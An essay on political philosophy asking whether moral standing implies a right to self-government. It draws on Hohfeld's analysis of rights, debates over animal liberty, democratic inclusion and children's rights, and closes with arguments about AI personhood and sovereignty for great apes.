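# Moral Standing and the Right to Rule: Whether One Depends on the Other

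## What moral standing and sovereignty are, and why one does not contain the other

A being has moral standing, or moral status, if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe something to it directly. Sovereignty is final authority over a territory or a people, together with immunity from outside rule. Without a further premise, these definitions do not imply that a people, a child or an animal that matters morally must have some right to run its own life, or that a being with no say in anything has no claim on anyone, although both inferences come naturally.

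### Patients, agents and persons

*The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a thing as having moral status if it matters morally, at least a little, and matters for its own sake, not just because of what it does for others. If there is a moral reason not to make a dog suffer, and that reason would hold even if no human being ever minded, then the dog has moral standing. On most views a car has none, so someone who scratches a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour, not the car. Philosophers call any being with moral standing a moral patient, whether or not it can act morally itself.

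A moral agent is a being whose acts can be right or wrong and who can deserve praise or blame for them, such as a driver deciding whether to stop after an accident. Most adults are both agents and patients, while a baby is only a patient. A person, in the sense that matters for questions of rule, is a moral patient with the higher capacities that many theories tie to full rights, such as reasoning about what is right and forming a plan of life. A woman who considers whether she ought to leave her job to look after her father is using both capacities. Many philosophers use "moral person" more broadly, for every being with full moral status, which most people would grant to infants. The narrower sense has the advantage of separating mattering morally from being able to run a life.

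### Four things people mean by "a right"

Much of the trouble comes from the word "right", which covers several different relations. The standard way of sorting them comes from *Fundamental Legal Conceptions As Applied in Judicial Reasoning* by the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, which began as two law journal articles of 1913 and 1917. Hohfeld wrote about legal rights, and philosophers have since applied his scheme to moral ones. The definitions and examples below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005).

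| Kind of right | A has it when | The other party's position | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | B has a duty to A to do, or not do, something | Duty | An employee's right to her wages |
| Liberty (Hohfeld's "privilege") | A has no duty not to do something | No claim that A refrain | Picking up a shell on the beach |
| Power | A can alter her own or someone else's rights and duties | Liability to the change | A captain's right to order a midshipman to scrub the deck |
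| Immunity | B cannot alter A's rights and duties | Disability, or lack of power | US citizens' freedom from any duty to kneel daily before a cross, which Congress cannot impose |

A power in this sense is a normative ability, not strength. The captain's order gives the sailor a duty he did not have before. A robber can force a passer-by to hand over a wallet but cannot create a duty to do so.

One kind of right can exist without another, as an example from Hohfeld shows. The owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not agree to keep out of his way. He now has a liberty to eat the salad, so eating it violates nobody's right. But he has no claim against their interference, so an owner who holds the dish too tightly for him to reach the salad violates no right of his. A person can also have a power without a liberty. A landowner who has contracted with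 one neighbour never to sell to another still has the power to transfer the land to that other neighbour by selling it, but he has no liberty, as against the first neighbour, to make the sale.

### Kinds of rule

We can define the forms of rule with these four pieces. Ownership is a bundle of rights to possess, use, exclude others from, transfer and destroy a thing. The owner of a computer has a liberty to use it, a claim that others leave it alone, powers to lend it, sell it or abandon it, and an immunity against other people selling it without her consent. Every part of the bundle has limits. She may not use the computer to break into someone else's, and the state may be able to seize it as evidence.

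Jurisdiction is the right to make and apply rules over a defined set of persons, places or matters. For example, a town council can set parking rules for its own streets but not for the next town's, and this right does not give it ownership of the cars parked there.

Authority is the right to command, matched by a duty of those commanded to obey. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a government sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and drivers acquire a duty to keep to it. Most theorists think that such a duty is content-independent, meaning that it comes from who gave the directive and not from the merits of 55 over 60. This kind of authority is practical, whereas a doctor's authority about a diagnosis is theoretical, because her word is a reason to believe something and not an order. Practical authority can mean merely a liberty to issue and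 enforce directives, a power to impose duties by issuing them, or both of these together with a claim to rule that the subjects must respect. Himma holds in *The Nature of Authority* that authoritative directives govern the behaviour of rationally competent beings, which limits who can be subject to authority. On that view, a father who lifts a crawling baby away from the stairs controls the baby but does not have authority over it in the strict sense, because he has not directed it to do anything.

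A regime is legitimate if it is morally permissible for it to rule by coercion. *Facing Authority* (Fossen 2024) begins with a person whose friends call on her to join a protest against the regime, and who has to decide whether the regime is legitimate or only claims to be. Philosophers disagree about what the word covers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls and Arthur Ripstein connect legitimacy primarily with the justification of coercive power, while for Joseph Raz a legitimate authority holds the right to rule and creates obligations to obey. The narrower usage is easier to work with because it keeps the permission to coerce separate from the duty to obey.

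Self-government is deciding one's own affairs, as an individual or a group. An adult who refuses an operation governs herself, and so does a village that elects its own council. Self-government consists partly of liberties, but it also includes what consent theorists describe as a power to regulate one's own life and one's moral relations with others by promising, permitting and refusing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the term's core meaning as "supreme authority within a territory". A police chief commands her officers but is not sovereign, because she answers to someone above her. A state is sovereign over the matters on which it answers to nobody else, and these need not include everything. Many members of the European Union, for example, are sovereign over defence but not over their currencies. Sovereignty also has an external aspect, which is that other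 states may not interfere with how a sovereign governs its territory, much as a law against trespass keeps strangers off private land.

All of these words also have a descriptive use, in which a regime has "authority" because people generally obey it. A junta may have a lot of authority in this sense without having the right to rule, which is what the argument concerns.

### The argument from claims and powers

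Put in Hohfeld's terms, the case for keeping moral standing and sovereignty apart is short.

1. Moral standing consists of claims on others.
2. Sovereignty consists of powers and immunities.
3. Having a claim does not entail having a power.
4. So any inference from standing to sovereignty, or from a lack of sovereignty to a lack of standing, needs a further premise.

The premise about standing fits the non-utilitarian view best. On that view, others owe a being with moral status certain treatment, and they wrong it if they withhold that treatment without justification. Full moral status, the highest degree, brings a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, and some philosophers add strong reasons to aid it and treat it fairly. All of these concern how others must treat the being, and none is a right to give orders. Full status is also not usually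 thought to rule out paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a seven-year-old girl, who has full status even though adults may overrule her on some matters for her own good.

Utilitarians would say instead that a being has moral standing if its welfare must be counted in working out which act has the best consequences. They need not add that we owe the being anything. Standing in this sense does not imply a right to rule, because a hen's pain can count in the calculation without the hen having any right to decide what happens.

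Besides its powers and immunities, a sovereign state has liberties and claims, including a claim that other states not interfere. But an animal with moral standing, such as a tortoise, might also have a claim against interference. The powers to make law and the immunity from anyone else's law set a sovereign apart.

The argument depends mainly on the point that having a claim does not entail having a normative power, which follows from the definitions. A has a claim when B has a duty to A. A normative power is an ability to alter duties by following a recognised procedure, such as giving an order or making a promise. A can therefore have a claim without being able to change B's duty or create new ones. A child, for example, has a claim against abuse from birth, long before she can order, promise, consent or waive. Everyone else has a duty not to abuse her, whatever anyone has signed or said.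 A baby's crying changes what its parents ought to do, but it does so because the baby is hungry, not because the baby has given an order.

Some moral claims seem to come with an immunity. For example, no one else can waive a child's claim not to be abused. But this immunity protects only that claim. A seven-year-old is still subject to her parents' rules about bedtime, whereas a sovereign is immune from being ruled by outsiders at all.

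The two halves of the conclusion are logically equivalent. Saying that whatever has moral standing has a right to govern itself is the same as saying that whatever lacks that right lacks moral standing, so anyone who rejects one claim must reject the other. The version that starts from a being's actual powerlessness is weaker still, because it must first show that a being without power also lacks the right to govern itself.

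Will theorists of rights, including Kant and H. L. A. Hart, would object to separating claims from powers. They hold that the function of a right is to give its holder control over someone else's duty, so every right includes a power. Hart called the right-holder "a small scale sovereign". If he was correct, a being with rights already has a little sovereignty. But this account has serious drawbacks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights explains. It implies that infants, animals and comatose adults have no rights, not even a right against torture. It also implies that holders can waive all their rights, though many people think no one can waive the right not to be a slave. Interest theorists, who hold that rights serve to further their holders' interests, avoid both results, but their account has other difficulties. For example, a wife may have a great interest in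 the lottery paying out on her husband's winning ticket, but she has no right that it pay him.

The argument does not depend on settling this dispute. Will theorists are concerned with which claims count as rights, so they can deny that infants have rights and still accept that adults have duties to infants for the infants' own sake. The power at issue is also much narrower than the power to rule. The owner of a computer can decide whether her friend may use it, but this does not let her make law for the friend.

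The argument establishes a logical gap between moral standing and sovereignty, but a moral premise might still connect them. Political philosophy has a similar case in legitimacy and authority. A 2014 post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a political philosophy blog, defines legitimacy as a moral permission to coerce and authority as a moral power to create duties of obedience. Most theories ground both on the same principles, so that a government has both or neither, but the two are logically independent. The post illustrates this with "pacifist democracy", a theory on which everyone ought to obey a central deliberative council that has no permission to use force. Someone who thinks that authority and legitimacy always go together therefore has to explain why.

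Anyone who thinks that moral standing brings self-government with it must also give a reason why. A. John Simmons and Leslie Green assert that all persons have a right not to have others impose duties on them, and that they can give up this right only by consenting. Locke held something close to this about everyone who has reached the age of maturity. If this premise is true, then being a person does give someone an immunity from other people's rule. But the immunity depends on the premise, which is a substantial moral thesis that many philosophers reject, and which doesn't cover moral patients who are not persons.

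### Four cases

If moral standing and the right to govern are independent, there should be examples of each without the other. "Right to govern" here covers both self-government and authority over others.

| | Has a right to govern | Has no right to govern |
|---|---|---|
| **Has moral standing** | An adult citizen | An infant |
| **Has no moral standing of its own** | A state or corporation | A stone |

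Every cell is disputed. A will theorist would deny that the infant has rights, though not necessarily that it matters morally. Some philosophers doubt that infants have full moral status, a dispute that belongs with the arguments about children and adults with cognitive disabilities. Others have suggested that infants hold a kind of sovereignty, which their parents exercise for them. This is hard to explain without circularity, because one has to say what makes the sovereignty the infant's if somebody else makes all the decisions.

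The adult citizen is the least controversial case, but philosophers disagree about the extent of even her self-government. Hobbes thought subjects transfer their rights to the sovereign in return for protection and keep little beyond the right to preserve themselves. Philosophical anarchists think the citizen keeps nearly all her rights, since she has probably never consented to any government.

Anarchists would also classify the state differently. If authority requires consent and hardly anyone consents, states have no authority and belong in the same cell as the stone, with neither authority nor moral standing. Others might argue that states do have moral standing. People speak of the rights of peoples, and Matthew Kramer's version of the interest theory includes groups among the parties that can hold rights. If a nation or a company has interests beyond those of its members, it may have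 some standing of its own. The more common view is that states hold their powers for the sake of the people they govern. Judges also hold powers that their own interests could not justify, such as the power to send a convict to prison for life.

Environmental philosophers ask whether mountains and landscapes have moral standing, so the stone may not be a safe example of something without it. If a mountain does matter for its own sake, then like the infant it would have moral standing but no right to govern, and would be another example of how the two can be separate.

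The argument can hold even if many cases in the table are reclassified. It needs only one clear case of standing without a right to govern, and one clear case of authority without standing, to show that neither implies the other. The infant is a better case than the state, because the infant's place in the table depends on views that most people hold, while the state's depends on two disputed views.

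### Six grounds for ruling someone else

None of this gives anybody the right to rule the infant. If a being has no right to govern itself, it is still an open question who, if anyone, may govern it. A stranger may not walk off with a baby just because the baby is not self-governing. A would-be ruler needs a ground, meaning a fact that explains why the right to rule or own is his. Six such facts are often cited, each usually for a particular conclusion. These conclusions grant very different amounts of power, since ownership includes powers to sell and destroy, whereas legitimacy in the narrow sense is only a permission to coerce.

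- Creation and ownership: whoever made a being owns it, as a potter owns the pot.
- Custody and jurisdiction: whoever has a being in their keeping may make the rules it lives under.
- Hosting and authority: whoever provides the place or the means by which a being lives may tell it what to do, as a householder might a lodger.
- Prediction and authority: whoever can tell what a being will choose, better than the being itself can, may do the choosing.
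- Identity and authority: whoever is the same being, or a being of the same kind, may decide on its behalf.
- Competence and legitimacy: whoever would govern a being better than it governs itself may do so by force.

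## Whether moral standing gives a right to self-government

Moral standing does not by definition give a being the right to run its own life, but it might do so when combined with a further moral premise. Political philosophers offer four main candidates for that premise. The being may have an interest in liberty. Its equality with others may entitle it to an equal say. Living at someone else's mercy may wrong it, however kind that person is. Finally, people whose decisions affect or bind it may owe it a say in those decisions.

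Children and adults with severe cognitive disabilities are the hardest cases for all four. Almost everyone agrees that they have moral standing, yet most societies do not let them fully govern themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* (2002) notes that children in most jurisdictions may not vote, marry, buy alcohol or do paid work. These restrictions could be unjust, so their existence doesn't refute a premise. It is fairer to test a premise by asking whether the reason behind it applies to a two-year-old at all.

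### An interest in liberty

On the interest theory of rights, a being has a right to govern itself if self-government benefits it enough. Much of the debate about whether it does concerns animals. Cochrane (2009) argued in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake, although we owe them a good deal in other ways.

Cochrane counts something as in a being's interest only if it makes life go better for that being. He thinks liberty is in people's interest because they are autonomous, meaning that they can frame, revise and pursue their own conception of a good life. Liberty can also be pleasant and help us get what we want, but he thinks neither is enough to explain why it is good for us. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has good friends, a loving wife and a pleasant life, all staged by a television programme using actors.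 Most of us think he would be better off knowing the truth, even if it made him less happy. Cochrane also imagines a slave whose upbringing has left her wanting above all to serve her master. She gets what she wants, but most of us still think freedom would be in her interest. On Cochrane's account, both people are autonomous, but somebody else has settled their conception of a good life for them.

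The slave's case is better evidence than Truman's that the loss of liberty is itself bad, because she knows who controls her. Everyone around Truman is lying to him, and we may be objecting to the lies.

Cochrane grants that fish, frogs, rats and cats have desires, but he finds little evidence that they can reflect on those desires and change them. He compares a horse that people have bred and trained for show-jumping with a human being whom people have bred and trained for gymnastics. The gymnast's treatment is obviously harmful, because she could have chosen another life. If nobody hurts the horse or keeps it in bad conditions, it is much less clear what it has lost. Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, sets out Cochrane's reasoning in numbered steps, which come to this:

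1. A being has a moral right to liberty only if it has a sufficient intrinsic interest in liberty.
2. It has an intrinsic interest in liberty only if liberty makes its life go better in itself, and not just by leading to other goods.
3. Liberty does this only for autonomous beings.
4. Animals are not autonomous.
5. So animals have no moral right to liberty.

Great apes, whales and dolphins may be exceptions to the fourth step. They can learn to communicate with signs, and anecdotes of gorillas expressing regret would suggest that gorillas reflect on what they have done. But some experiments suggest that even great apes cannot hold back their immediate desires. Cochrane does not claim to know whether these species are autonomous, but suggests that we might treat them as if they were, to be safe.

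Cochrane also defends the third step against two rival views. The philosopher Tom Regan thought that many animals have "preference autonomy", because they have preferences and act to satisfy them. Cochrane agrees, but says that a dog can do this without being free. A well-kept pet can pursue food, company and exercise even though its owner controls its life, whereas a slave with a kind master cannot choose a life of her own. Paul Taylor, an environmental philosopher, thought it good for any living thing to be free to pursue its biological ends. Cochrane replies that this confuses being a good specimen with doing well. A stag that fights over territory is behaving as stags naturally do, but it is worse off if it loses and is badly injured.

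Schmidt doesn't dispute that animals lack an intrinsic interest in liberty, but he denies that if liberty is only a means to other goods, we can disregard it and provide those goods directly. He argues that a range of options can be valuable even when nobody can say in advance which option will matter. We often don't know what an animal wants, we can't ask it, and what it wants may change as it gets older. Lacking control can also do harm. In a 1967 experiment that Schmidt describes, Martin Seligman and Steve Maier gave two groups of dogs the same electric shocks, but only one group could end the shocks by pressing a panel. Those dogs recovered quickly. The dogs that had no control later showed signs of learned helplessness, becoming passive in the face of stress.

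Other replies to Cochrane are more ambitious. *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* defends a view of liberty as the absence of interference or domination, rather than as control over one's own life. It argues that any being capable of agency has an interest in such liberty, and that a right should protect this interest. *Liberty and valuing sentient life* starts from widespread public concern about animal suffering, and argues that our ordinary ways of valuing animals already support the view that they have an intrinsic interest in liberty.

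Even if these replies succeed, they don't establish a right to self-government. Schmidt concludes that there is a presumption in favour of giving animals more opportunities, but that other goods can outweigh it. He describes Tommy, a dog on a street in Santiago, who got his food from one family but came and went as he pleased. Tommy had far more freedom than most pets, and this was probably good for him. But the residents could have given him that freedom and still kept the right to make rules about dogs. An interest in roaming may support a claim to roam, but it doesn't support the powers to consent and refuse that self-government requires.

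On this premise, some children have an interest in self-government and others do not. Cochrane accepts paternalism towards children, addicts and "the mentally disabled" because, he says, they lack the capacity for autonomy. A two-year-old has no plan of life for her parents to override when they put her to bed, but a fifteen-year-old who has decided to become a vet does. Cochrane's categories are also too broad for adults, since many people with addictions or learning disabilities can work out what they want from life. But these are objections to how he sorts people, not to his reason for accepting paternalism. If an interest in self-government depends on autonomy, a being with moral standing but no autonomy does not have that interest.

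### Equality and an equal say

An argument from equality may seem to do better, because it does not start from any special ability. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano gave one of the best-known versions in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). Christiano argues that a just society should advance everyone's interests equally, and that people should be able to see that it does. But people disagree about what equal treatment requires, and each person tends to judge in a way that suits her own interests and experience. If some people settle these disagreements for everybody, the rest have good reason to think that their interests count for less. Giving everyone an equal say avoids this.

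The argument is powerful, but an equal say is not self-government. One voter among a million controls almost nothing, and she must obey even the laws she voted against. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) accordingly denies that democracy is valuable because it realises autonomy or self-government, and justifies it by social equality instead. Kolodny (2023) develops this idea into a general claim against inferiority, meaning that no one should stand above or below anyone else. On this view, a woman without a vote has a complaint even if her vote would never have changed a result, because others have a power over her that she lacks over them.

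*Democracy and Social Equality* argues from a series of cases that inequalities of power do not themselves amount to social inequality and are at most contingently related to it. This is plausible for small differences in power. If a group of friends always lets one of them choose the restaurant, she has more power than the others without being their superior. It is less plausible for a law that bars a class of adults from voting for life, because such a law publicly ranks them below other adults, whatever its effects.

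An infant has no opinion about how society should be run, so she couldn't use an equal say. If her father voted on her behalf, he would have two votes and neither would reflect her judgement. Her interests can still count equally when other people vote. Older children do have opinions, and a clever twelve-year-old may understand an election better than some adult voters do. The usual reply is that childhood is temporary and everyone spends the same number of years without a vote, so the rule doesn't create a permanent lower class.

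That reply does not work for an adult with a lifelong cognitive disability. If the state denies her the vote at eighteen, it excludes her permanently, while her classmates get to vote. The equality argument therefore gives her a much stronger case than it gives a child, even where the two have similar abilities. Anyone who can express a choice between candidates probably has a claim to vote on these grounds. The vote would give her a share in governing the country, but it would not settle whether she may refuse an operation or decide where to live.

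### Living at another's mercy

Republican theories of liberty, which Philip Pettit has done most to revive, hold that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life arbitrarily, even if he never does. Republicans consider a slave unfree even if her kind master leaves her alone, because he could interfere whenever he liked. As Cochrane explains, she would count as free if freedom were only the absence of interference. If any being with moral standing can be wronged in this way, then its standing gives it a complaint against having a master.

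The slave has a complaint partly because she understands her position. She has to watch the master's moods, and she knows she can keep what she enjoys only while he allows it. Schmidt doubts that animals could care about this kind of status, and asks why they should mind a power over them that nobody uses. The same doubt applies to a baby, who does not know that her parents could mistreat her.

Another reason to object to absolute power is that the holder's kindness may not last, and this applies to any being that can be harmed, whether or not it understands the risk. A horse with a devoted owner may have an excellent life until the owner needs money and sells it for slaughter. A baby with loving parents faces a similar risk if the law lets parents do whatever they like.

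Checks can make power less arbitrary without transferring it to the person under it. Courts, inspectors, teachers and relatives can all check what parents do, and a guardian may have to answer to a judge. For an adult who can complain, vote and go to court, having some control of her own may be the only reliable check, so in her case non-domination leads to something like self-government. A person with profound disabilities may need someone else to complain for her. She has as strong a claim as anybody not to live under unchecked power, but that claim concerns how others may rule her and leaves open whether they may rule her at all.

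### Being affected and being bound

Only one of the four premises leads directly from moral standing to political power: the idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under this premise, having affected interests seems to be enough for a say. Infants have interests, and so do frogs in a marsh that a council plans to drain.

Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) took the all-affected principle further than most of its supporters had. The principle gives a vote to everyone a decision affects, but who is affected depends on what gets decided, and what gets decided depends on who takes part, so we cannot identify the affected people first and then let them vote. Goodin concluded that the principle should cover everyone whom any possible decision could affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote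 on nearly everything.

Robert Nozick had already given a simpler reason to doubt the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her choice has a large effect on all four, but none of them has a right to vote on whom she marries. The example also shows that the principle can work against self-government, because I govern myself less as more of the people affected by my decisions get a say in them. A supporter could restrict the principle to public decisions, but would then have to explain which decisions are public, and could not do so by appealing to their effects on people's interests.

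A more modest version gives a say to everyone who is subject to a decision, as citizens are subject to the law. This seems to strengthen the case for including children, who live under more rules than most adults, and would strengthen it even more for people under guardianship. Yet Robert Dahl did not include everyone subject to the law. His *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), which contains the classic statement of who should belong to a democracy, includes all adult members of the association except transients and people "proved to be mentally defective". He left out children and some disabled adults because he did not think them competent to judge their own interests.

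Whether that exception is arbitrary depends on what "subject" means. If it means having a duty to obey, then on Himma's view of authority a baby isn't subject to the law, since she cannot follow a directive. If it means being exposed to coercion, a baby is subject, and so is a cow. But the usual reason for giving coerced people a say is that whoever coerces them owes them a justification they could assess and reject. Someone else has to assess that justification for a baby or a cow. They may be entitled to have their interests represented when a council decides about a hospital or a marsh, but having a representative is not the same as governing themselves.

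Another question is how far either principle extends. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) says that his critics dispute, among other things, what kind of group democratic principles apply to. A tourist is subject to the law of the country she visits, and tariffs affect farmers thousands of miles away. If the tourist and the farmers don't get a vote, this isn't because they matter less than the citizens.

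### Equal consideration with unequal rights

Brennan and Noggle (1997), in *The Moral Status of Children*, hold that a child's interests deserve the same consideration as an adult's, but that adults may treat her in ways they may not treat one another. These claims are consistent because people with equal moral standing can have different rights, as adults do. A surgeon may cut people open and an accountant may not, though the accountant's life is no less important. Equal consideration rules out treating someone differently without a good reason. A seven-year-old's limited grasp of money is a good reason not to let her sign a mortgage, but it doesn't justify caring less about whether she is in pain.

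On this view, if a child matters as much as her parents do, they must justify their power over her by appealing to her interests. *Special Agents* describes a fiduciary model of this kind, in which parents have some discretion, free from outside interference, only as long as they carry out their duties to the child.

Critics can accept the logic of this approach but reject its assumptions about who is competent. Many people whom courts have placed under guardianship can make their own decisions with help. In supported decision-making, a person chooses someone she trusts to explain the options, help her think through the consequences and communicate her choice to doctors, landlords or banks. She still makes the decision herself, whereas in substituted decision-making a guardian makes it for her. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires states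 to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to provide the support they may need to exercise it.

In a similar philosophical argument from 2007, Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers claimed that a person with a cognitive disability can develop her own idea of a good life with the help of a collaborator, who works as a kind of mental prosthesis. A person who walks on an artificial leg is still the one walking, and a person's values may likewise still be her own if she needs help to put them into words. Almost everyone relies on this kind of help to some extent, taking advice from parents, teachers and friends when forming a plan of life.

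This is a strong reply to anyone who infers incapacity from a diagnosis, and it means that many more people have a right to self-government than courts have assumed. But it relies on their having, with support, the capacities that self-government requires, so it does not establish that moral standing is enough without those capacities. Nobody can discover what some people want in a complicated matter, such as a choice between two cancer treatments. A supporter who claims to report such a person's decision is really making it himself. The same person may still be able to govern other parts of her life. If she has clear preferences about food, music and company, she ought to have her way about these.

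Moral standing can give someone a claim to help in becoming self-governing, which is different from already having the right to govern oneself. Because a disabled woman matters for her own sake, others may owe her the support that would let her make her own decisions. A child may likewise have a claim to an upbringing that will make her able to run her own life. Neither claim applies to a being that no help could make self-governing.

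### What personhood adds

All of this points towards personhood, which requires capacities for moral reasoning and planning that a tortoise and an infant lack. In *Political Liberalism*, John Rawls makes capacities like these the basis of citizenship. He says that free and equal citizens have two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act on them for their own sake. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a worthwhile life. These are psychological capacities, not powers in Hohfeld's sense. Rawls treats them as necessary and sufficient for full and equal membership of society in questions of political justice.

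Rawls requires both because he sees society as a fair system of cooperation. Someone who had ends of her own but no sense of justice would not recognise that other people's claims matter in their own right. If she had a sense of justice but no ends of her own, she would have nothing to gain from cooperating, and nothing that other people could help or hinder. A being with both can offer justifications to others and is owed them in return. These abilities explain why some beings should have a share in making the rules, which moral standing alone did not.

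Rawls holds that all citizens who have the minimum of each capacity have equal rights, however far they exceed it. In his view, children meet the requirement because they have the potential to develop the capacities, but he put off any full discussion of people who will never have them. Critics including Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum have found this inadequate. Rawls also gives children the protection of justice long before they get the vote, so even in his theory a person can be a member of society without taking part in government.

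Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that neither of Rawls's two moral powers requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Understanding principles of justice and applying them to cases are cognitive abilities, and Rawls never says that they must come with any particular feeling. Theories of desire that require feeling are controversial, and Rawls's account of the person is supposed to avoid controversial claims about the mind. They conclude that an AI system with both powers would be a person even if it felt nothing, and would be entitled to "full political enfranchisement".

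Many people will reply that nobody can owe anything to a being with no experiences, because nothing can go well or badly for it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would answer that a being with a conception of the good has ends that others can advance or obstruct, and that this is enough for it to need justifications from them. The two sides disagree about whether thwarting an end can wrong someone who will never feel disappointed. People sometimes think it can, as when they keep a promise to a dead friend, but the friend was once able to care about the promise in the ordinary way, and an artificial person might never have had that ability.

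Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that an AI system could have either sentience or political membership without the other. If a system could suffer but lacked the two moral powers, we would have duties to it, though they think these would be much less demanding than our duties to a person. They would count a system with the powers but no feelings as a fellow citizen.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that any such system exists. Language models show a good grasp of moral arguments but do not act on them consistently, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call it fanciful to suppose that current systems could pursue a conception of the good over a lifetime as people do. They also doubt that a system lasting a few minutes could be a person, since the two powers belong to someone with lasting commitments. They expect that artificial persons, if there ever are any, will result from deliberate design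 rather than emerge by accident as models improve.

Nor do they conclude that artificial persons should simply have the rights that humans have. They consider four responses:

- *Revise*: add sentience to Rawls's requirements, so that only beings with feelings can be persons.
- *Reject*: give up Rawls's conception of the person for a more contentious one that excludes such systems.
- *Extend*: give artificial persons the same rights and duties as human ones.
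- *Rethink*: accept that they are persons, and work out afresh what the two kinds of person owe each other.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour rethinking the terms of justice for artificial persons rather than extending human terms to them. Extending them would go wrong, they argue, because our principles of justice rest on the assumption that people are mortal, vulnerable and roughly equal in ability. Rawls thought that people have reason to cooperate partly because no one is strong enough to dominate the rest and resources are moderately scarce. An artificial person might live indefinitely and need electricity instead of food, so it might have little reason to cooperate with humans even if it were able to. Elections require us to be able to count the voters, which would be difficult if a system could copy itself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether humans and artificial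 persons would share a constitution or live as separate groups under something like international law.

The promise of full enfranchisement is in some tension with this conclusion. If artificial persons might have their own constitution, enfranchisement need not mean voting alongside humans. The most natural reading is that personhood guarantees a say in the terms one lives under, while the form of that say depends on other facts. This is a right to self-government that moral standing alone does not give, though it is less definite than the rights adult human citizens now have.

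### Whether personhood comes in one piece

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers to solve some problem. They reject the idea that a being's capacities determine whether it is a person. A community can confer parts of the bundle separately, just as ownership can be divided so that someone may use a piece of land but not sell it. It could therefore hold an AI system responsible for harm without giving it a vote, which they call "sanctionability without suffrage".

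Under existing law, something can be a legal person without governing itself. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage, which is useful when the owner is abroad or cannot be found. The ship is a person in law because it has liabilities, but nobody thinks it should have a say in anything. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to look after it. This gives the river legal protections but not self-government.

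These cases show that legal personality does not imply self-government. They are weaker evidence about moral personhood, since nobody could wrong a ship by denying it a vote. Leibo and colleagues would reject this distinction because they regard both moral and legal personhood as statuses that communities confer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject such views because they hold that we owe respect to anything with the properties that make us worthy of respect, whether or not we choose to recognise it. Roman slavery gives their position some support. We want to say that Roman law was wrong about the slaves when it treated them as property, not merely that another arrangement would have been more useful. A pragmatist can also condemn slavery, but has more trouble explaining why the slaves were entitled to freedom before any community agreed that they were.

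Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, separates instrumental reasons for giving something legal personality, such as making it easier to assign liability, from inherent reasons, which concern what the thing deserves. He concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. He is especially doubtful about the liability argument. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay for an accident, which wouldn't help the victim if the car owned nothing. Leibo and colleagues mostly have in mind systems that earn money and pay for their own servers. Their proposal is more convincing for those systems than for the car, because a court would have something to seize.

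A more ambitious argument for AI autonomy starts from the fact that we let children take on adult freedoms as they become able to use them. Being made of silicon is not in itself a morally relevant difference. So if an AI system had the mental capacities that justify an adult's freedom, protection from abuse would not be enough, and it should also be able to own property, make contracts and choose its work. Most people would be horrified if parents genetically engineered children whose whole purpose was to serve them and who had no rights except against cruelty. Supporters of the argument say we should react similarly to a plan to build capable artificial minds as permanent servants.

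The comparison between AI systems and children is a good reason not to treat what something is made of as decisive. But it relies on children having moral standing for years before they have adult freedoms, so it assumes that standing alone does not entitle anyone to those freedoms. It also supports less than some of its defenders want. A grown child may leave home and spend her own money, but those freedoms give her no authority over her parents, and they would give an AI system no authority over anyone else. Its supporters also accept that we know far less about how AI systems would behave than about how children grow up, which may justify granting freedoms slowly.

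The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, takes the opposite position in its 2026 *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote the declaration's demand that AI systems must not have legal personhood and that nobody should design them to deserve it. They add that since 2022 a dozen US states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance.

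The declaration's two demands need different defences. Refusing legal personhood is easy to justify while no AI system is a person. If a system did deserve personhood, the refusal would need a justification that the system itself could assess, and inconvenience to humans would probably not be enough. The demand not to build such systems avoids this problem because it wrongs nobody who exists. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not endorse a ban, but they think we can choose whether to create an artificial person, but not whether we owe it respect once it exists.

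## Whether wild animals are sovereign

Philosophers have claimed sovereignty more directly for wild animals than for any other moral patients outside human politics. Some think humans should treat a chimpanzee troop's forest much as they would treat a foreign country, even though the troop has no laws, courts or ambassadors.

### Forest nations for apes

The idea grew out of a campaign for individual rights. In 1993 a group of philosophers and scientists launched the Great Ape Project with a Declaration on Great Apes, which demanded rights to life, liberty and protection from severe pain for chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. Cavalieri explains in *The Meaning of the Great Ape Project* that the project's supporters based their case on apes' close kinship with humans and on their reasoning, self-awareness and use of signs.

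Goodin, Pateman and Pateman (1997), in *Simian Sovereignty*, took the demand further. Declarations of human rights are written on the assumption that people will exercise their rights within a self-governing state, and a people's right to run its own affairs obliges outsiders not to interfere. If a declaration for apes follows the same model, apes need somewhere to govern themselves. Goodin and colleagues therefore explored how the world might set up an internationally protected, autonomous territory for them.

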